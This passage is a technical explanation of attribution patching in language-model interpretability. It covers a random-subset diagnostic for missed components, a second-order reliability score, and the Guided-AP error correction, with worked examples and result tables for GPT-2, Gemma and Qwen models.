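Suppose 100,000 components remain, with a typical (root-mean-square) effect of 0.002. If effects add up, the standard error of each difference is √(V/m), where V is the sum of the squared effects, here 0.4. With m = 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.0063. The largest of 100,000 differences that are pure noise is usually about 4.4 standard errors from zero. The limit is therefore about (4.4 + 2.3) × 0.0063 = 0.04, even if AtP\* missed nothing.

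This takes a tenth of the passes needed to patch every component separately, but halving the limit takes four times as many runs. Lowering it to about 0.013 would take 100,000 runs, and exact patching would then be the better choice. The top components have to be set aside first because, in the formula, a few large effects would increase V and loosen the limit for everything else.

In a test on a single prompt pair, the limit revealed the largest false negative reasonably early. In another test, with many pairs and no large false negative, the limit kept falling with more runs. In this test, the diagnostic took much less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair, because each run uses only one pair.

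With many pairs, however, the limit applies to a component's average effect. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that respond to only one name in IOI prompts. Such a component could determine the answer whenever that name appears and still have a small average effect.

### What happens with a redundant pair

The diagnostic assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of the single effects, and that the results in each group of runs follow a normal distribution, without much skew. For a single prompt pair, the first assumption largely implies the second, because a sum of many small independent contributions is approximately normal. Kramár and colleagues report that the distributions tended to look normal. They suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the data instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable, though it takes more compute.

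When pairs of components interact, the expected value of d is the component's own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. Take the OR circuit, where only ablating both heads lowers the metric. The interaction is −1, which gives these results for 10,000 runs:

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of one head | 0 | 0 |
| Expected difference d | −0.01 | −0.03 |
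| Runs that patch the first head | about 100 | about 300 |
| Runs that patch both heads | about 1 | about 9 |
| Chance that no run patches both | 37% | 0.01% |

The diagnostic slightly overstates the effect of each head and almost entirely misses their joint effect. A limit of 0.04 would be correct for single components, but patching this pair together could still remove the whole behaviour. The normality assumption also fails because the distribution is very skewed: at p = 0.03, the pair contributes −1 in about 9 of the 300 runs that patch the first head and nothing in the others.

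Interactions can also make the limit too low, which is worse. Suppose a behaviour needs 51 of the remaining components, so that patching any one of them lowers the metric by 1 and patching more has no further effect. At p = 0.03, a subset has a 22% chance of containing none of the other 50. The expected difference for each component is then −0.22, although its true effect is −1.

A model is unlikely to have 51 missed components of this kind, but a milder version of the problem is plausible. Three per cent of a million neurons is 30,000, and patching that many may disrupt the behaviour so badly that patching one more makes little difference. A smaller p reduces this risk. In the additive case, it doesn't increase the noise, since √(V/m) doesn't depend on p. However, each component still has to appear in enough runs for the t-test to work. When Kramár and colleagues used random subsets to rank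 components, values of p above 0.03 consistently did worse.

### The reliability score

The reliability score from *When Attribution Patching Lies* is meant to identify bad estimates without any patching:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g|)

A score of 0.1 means that adding the second-order term would change the estimate by 10%. For head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, the second-order term is 0.230 and the estimate is 0.174. Its score is therefore 1.32, above the recommended threshold of 0.3, so a researcher would have reason to examine this head despite its low rank.

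The score is less useful when the gradient and curvature are both close to zero at the base activation. Suppose the metric follows M(t) = 0.001t + 0.0001t² + t⁴ along the path from base to source. The first-order estimate is 0.001 and the second-order term is 0.0001, so R is 0.1 and the estimate looks reliable. The true effect is 1.0011, about a thousand times larger. The paper proves that R is close to the relative error |E|/|g| when the cubic remainder is small compared with the second-order term. That condition fails here because the remainder is nearly the whole effect.

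ReLU neurons with negative inputs are harder to handle when patched before the activation function, because R is then 0/0. The paper treats the score as infinite whenever the estimate is zero, so every such neuron counts as unreliable, whether or not it matters. The second-order correction adds nothing to the estimates for these neurons.

The corrected estimate may be inaccurate even when the score is informative. In the attention example where x moves from −6 to +2, the score is about 4, a clear warning, but the corrected estimate is still about nine times too small. A high score is a better reason to patch the component than to trust the corrected value.

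*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested how well the score detects relative errors above 50%, using 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the estimates, with 89% recall and 36% precision. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had errors this large, so bad estimates were roughly twice as common among the flagged ones as in the full set. About 64 bad estimates were not flagged.

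An AUC of only 0.70 also implies that, among the flagged components, those with higher scores were not more likely to be badly wrong. The score is therefore a coarse filter, at least on this data. Many of the highest scores probably belong to components with hardly any effect, where a tiny g inflates the ratio. The paper's other results support this, since the AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest when components were split into quarters by the length of δ or by true effect.

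The share of flagged components is uncertain because the paper's appendix reports only 7% for the same model and threshold. The appendix may cover mainly attention heads, whose estimates are fairly accurate, while the first test included neurons before their activation function.

### Correcting only the flagged components

The paper uses the score to decide where to apply the HVP correction. On GPT-2 small and IOI, with a threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged heads kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. That would leave a top-5 error of about 12.2%, compared with 12.0% after correcting every head.

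Correcting only some components probably doesn't save compute, though. The score contains δᵀHδ, which is twice the second-order correction. Once a researcher has computed the score for every component, they can correct all of them without any further backward passes.

Selection makes more sense if the two steps use different calculations. A shared HVP can give a rough score for all components at once, and the researcher can then use more compute on those with high scores. Exact patching is the natural choice for this second step.

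The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.3, selective correction reduced the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, while correcting every head reduced it by 72–90%. The median understates the benefit of selective correction, because the typical component has a low score and receives no correction. The absolute size of the second-order term is probably a better guide than R for finding missed components.

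### Estimating the shared error from a small sample

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, estimates the errors from exact patches instead of derivatives. It relies on three patterns in the errors:

- A few components carry most of the error. In a GPT-2 example, the four worst carried 80% of it.
- Errors on one prompt tend to share a sign. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43–51% of the cases, where each case is one layer on one prompt.
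- A component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. Between two halves of a set of prompts, the correlation of the heads' errors was 0.57 to 0.81.

On a single prompt, the method uses 256 exact patches per layer. It sorts the neurons by |g| into eight equal groups and patches eight random neurons from each. It then uses the median error of these 64 neurons to correct the estimate for every neuron it doesn't patch. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest remaining estimates.

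Suppose five unpatched neurons have errors of −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.01. The absolute errors add up to 0.09. If the sample gives a median of −0.02, adding it to all five estimates reduces the total to 0.05, although the last neuron's error grows from 0.01 to 0.03.

The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with two other ways of spending the same 256 patches on Gemma-2-9B. The numbers are average errors relative to patching the largest estimates and leaving the rest alone:

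| Task | Patch the largest estimates | Also shift the rest by the median error of those patches | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual completion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The errors of the top-ranked neurons don't predict those of the others well, and using them to correct the rest almost doubled the total error on two tasks. Using the median also matters, because a few large errors can distort a mean. Taking the mean of the same 64 errors instead reduced the improvement on IOI from 17% to 5%.

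The sample also uses patches that could have gone to high-ranked neurons. Zhang and colleagues show that the net gain equals the benefit of the best possible common shift, minus both the loss from estimating that shift imperfectly and the error that the displaced patches would have removed. On Gemma, the estimated shift captured 96–97% of the best shift's benefit, so a small sample was nearly as good as knowing all the errors for estimating the shift.

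### Results on neurons

The main comparison gives both methods the same running time. These are the reductions in mean absolute error relative to spending that time on patching the largest estimates:

| Model | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The correction uses 256 patches, which cover only 1% of the neurons in a Qwen3-32B layer.

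The errors are small enough for rounding to matter. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the reference effects with a more precise final calculation, the reductions on Gemma fell to 10–23%, but they recovered to 16–25% when the exact patches used the same precision. Anyone using the method should therefore compute the metric in high precision.

Guided-AP doesn't help much with false negatives, because verification alone already gave nearly perfect top-ten recall, and shifting every estimate by the same amount can't identify a missed neuron. For example, a neuron with a true effect of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.001 would have an estimate of −0.019 after a shift of −0.02. The method is more useful when someone needs accurate values for thousands of neurons, such as when adding up their effects.

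Whether that accuracy is worth the extra patches depends on the target. For a summed relative error of 2%, plain attribution patching was already good enough on all three Gemma tasks. For a target of 1%, the results varied:

- On IOI, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while verification alone needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds.
- On subject–verb agreement, verification alone needed 32 patches and 0.4 seconds, less than the 1.25 seconds for Guided-AP.
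- On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

### Correcting averages over many prompts

When a task has many prompts, researchers can use the errors measured on some prompts to correct the estimates on others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts, choosing the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. They then took each measured head's average estimate on 100 new groups and added its average error from the first 50.

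They also tried a version based on curvature, which gives each component a random sign in every HVP so that the mixed terms in a shared HVP average out. In the example with M = xy, the correction is then +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so it averages to the correct value of zero. The method used 400 HVPs.

The table shows how each correction changed the error of the average effects:

| Model | Task | Exact measurements | Random-sign HVPs |
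|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | IOI | +5% | −33% |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual completion | −75% | −46% |
| Qwen3-8B | Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI | +52% | −8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual completion | −79% | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Subject–verb agreement | −25% | +1% |

On factual completion, the method cut the error by 75–79% after measuring only 13–18% of the heads. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error. The estimates already track most of the variation between prompts, so the exact measurements are more useful for learning what the estimates get wrong. On subject–verb agreement, the improvements were too uncertain to establish a gain.

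The 52% increase on IOI probably occurred because the method measured each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate was large, and the error may be different on those prompts. Suppose a head has an error of −0.10 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the others. Its average error is −0.01. If all the measurements come from that tenth, the method adds −0.10 to the estimate and leaves an error of 0.09, nine times the size of the original. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid the bias but would require more measurements on heads that matter little.

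Zhang and colleagues also used the learned errors to decide which heads to patch on new prompts. This choice depends on the size of each head's error, not its sign. A head whose error is +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the rest has an average error of zero, but patching it would remove a lot of error on every prompt. With 16 patches per prompt, selecting heads this way on IOI lowered the error by 12% in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, even when they spread the computation for learning the errors over 10,000 prompts.

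At 1,000 prompts, patching more of the components with the largest estimates did better than learned selection in 108 of 120 comparisons and did worse in none. Correcting averages becomes worthwhile sooner, after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts in the cases where it helps. Neither use of the learned errors reliably improved recall of the most important heads.

### Choosing a procedure

The type of component and the number of prompts determine the first step. This table mostly follows the advice of Kramár and colleagues:

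| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs and residual stream | Exact patching, in fixed blocks if there are too many | Exact patching, or random subsets if there are too many |
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the query and key correction |
| Neurons after the activation function | Attribution patching with GradDrop | Attribution patching |

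Exact patching may be feasible for SAE features, which can be checked first by counting the active ones. Features that are inactive in both runs have no effect, and Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with only 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons.

The next steps depend on how much a missed component would matter:

1. For a list of promising components, patch the top of the ranking and stop there. If a few false positives don't matter either, even this check is optional.
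2. If an HVP is affordable, also patch the components with a large second-order term, wherever they rank. This would have brought up head 11 in layer 4.
3. If the conclusion depends on having found every important component, run the random-subset diagnostic on the rest. Suppose the tenth-largest verified effect is 0.05. A limit below 0.05 means that the top ten are complete at the chosen confidence level, as long as the diagnostic's assumptions hold. If the limit is higher, patch the component that set it, then add more runs.
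4. If the model may contain backups, repeat the search with the main components ablated. A low limit from the diagnostic doesn't rule out redundancy.

Guided-AP is worth adding only when the sizes of many small effects matter. On one prompt, 64 randomly chosen patches are enough to estimate the shared error. For averages over several thousand prompts, it is best to learn the errors on a random sample of prompts and test the correction on a few others with exact patching before applying it. This test matters because on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction would have made the averages worse.
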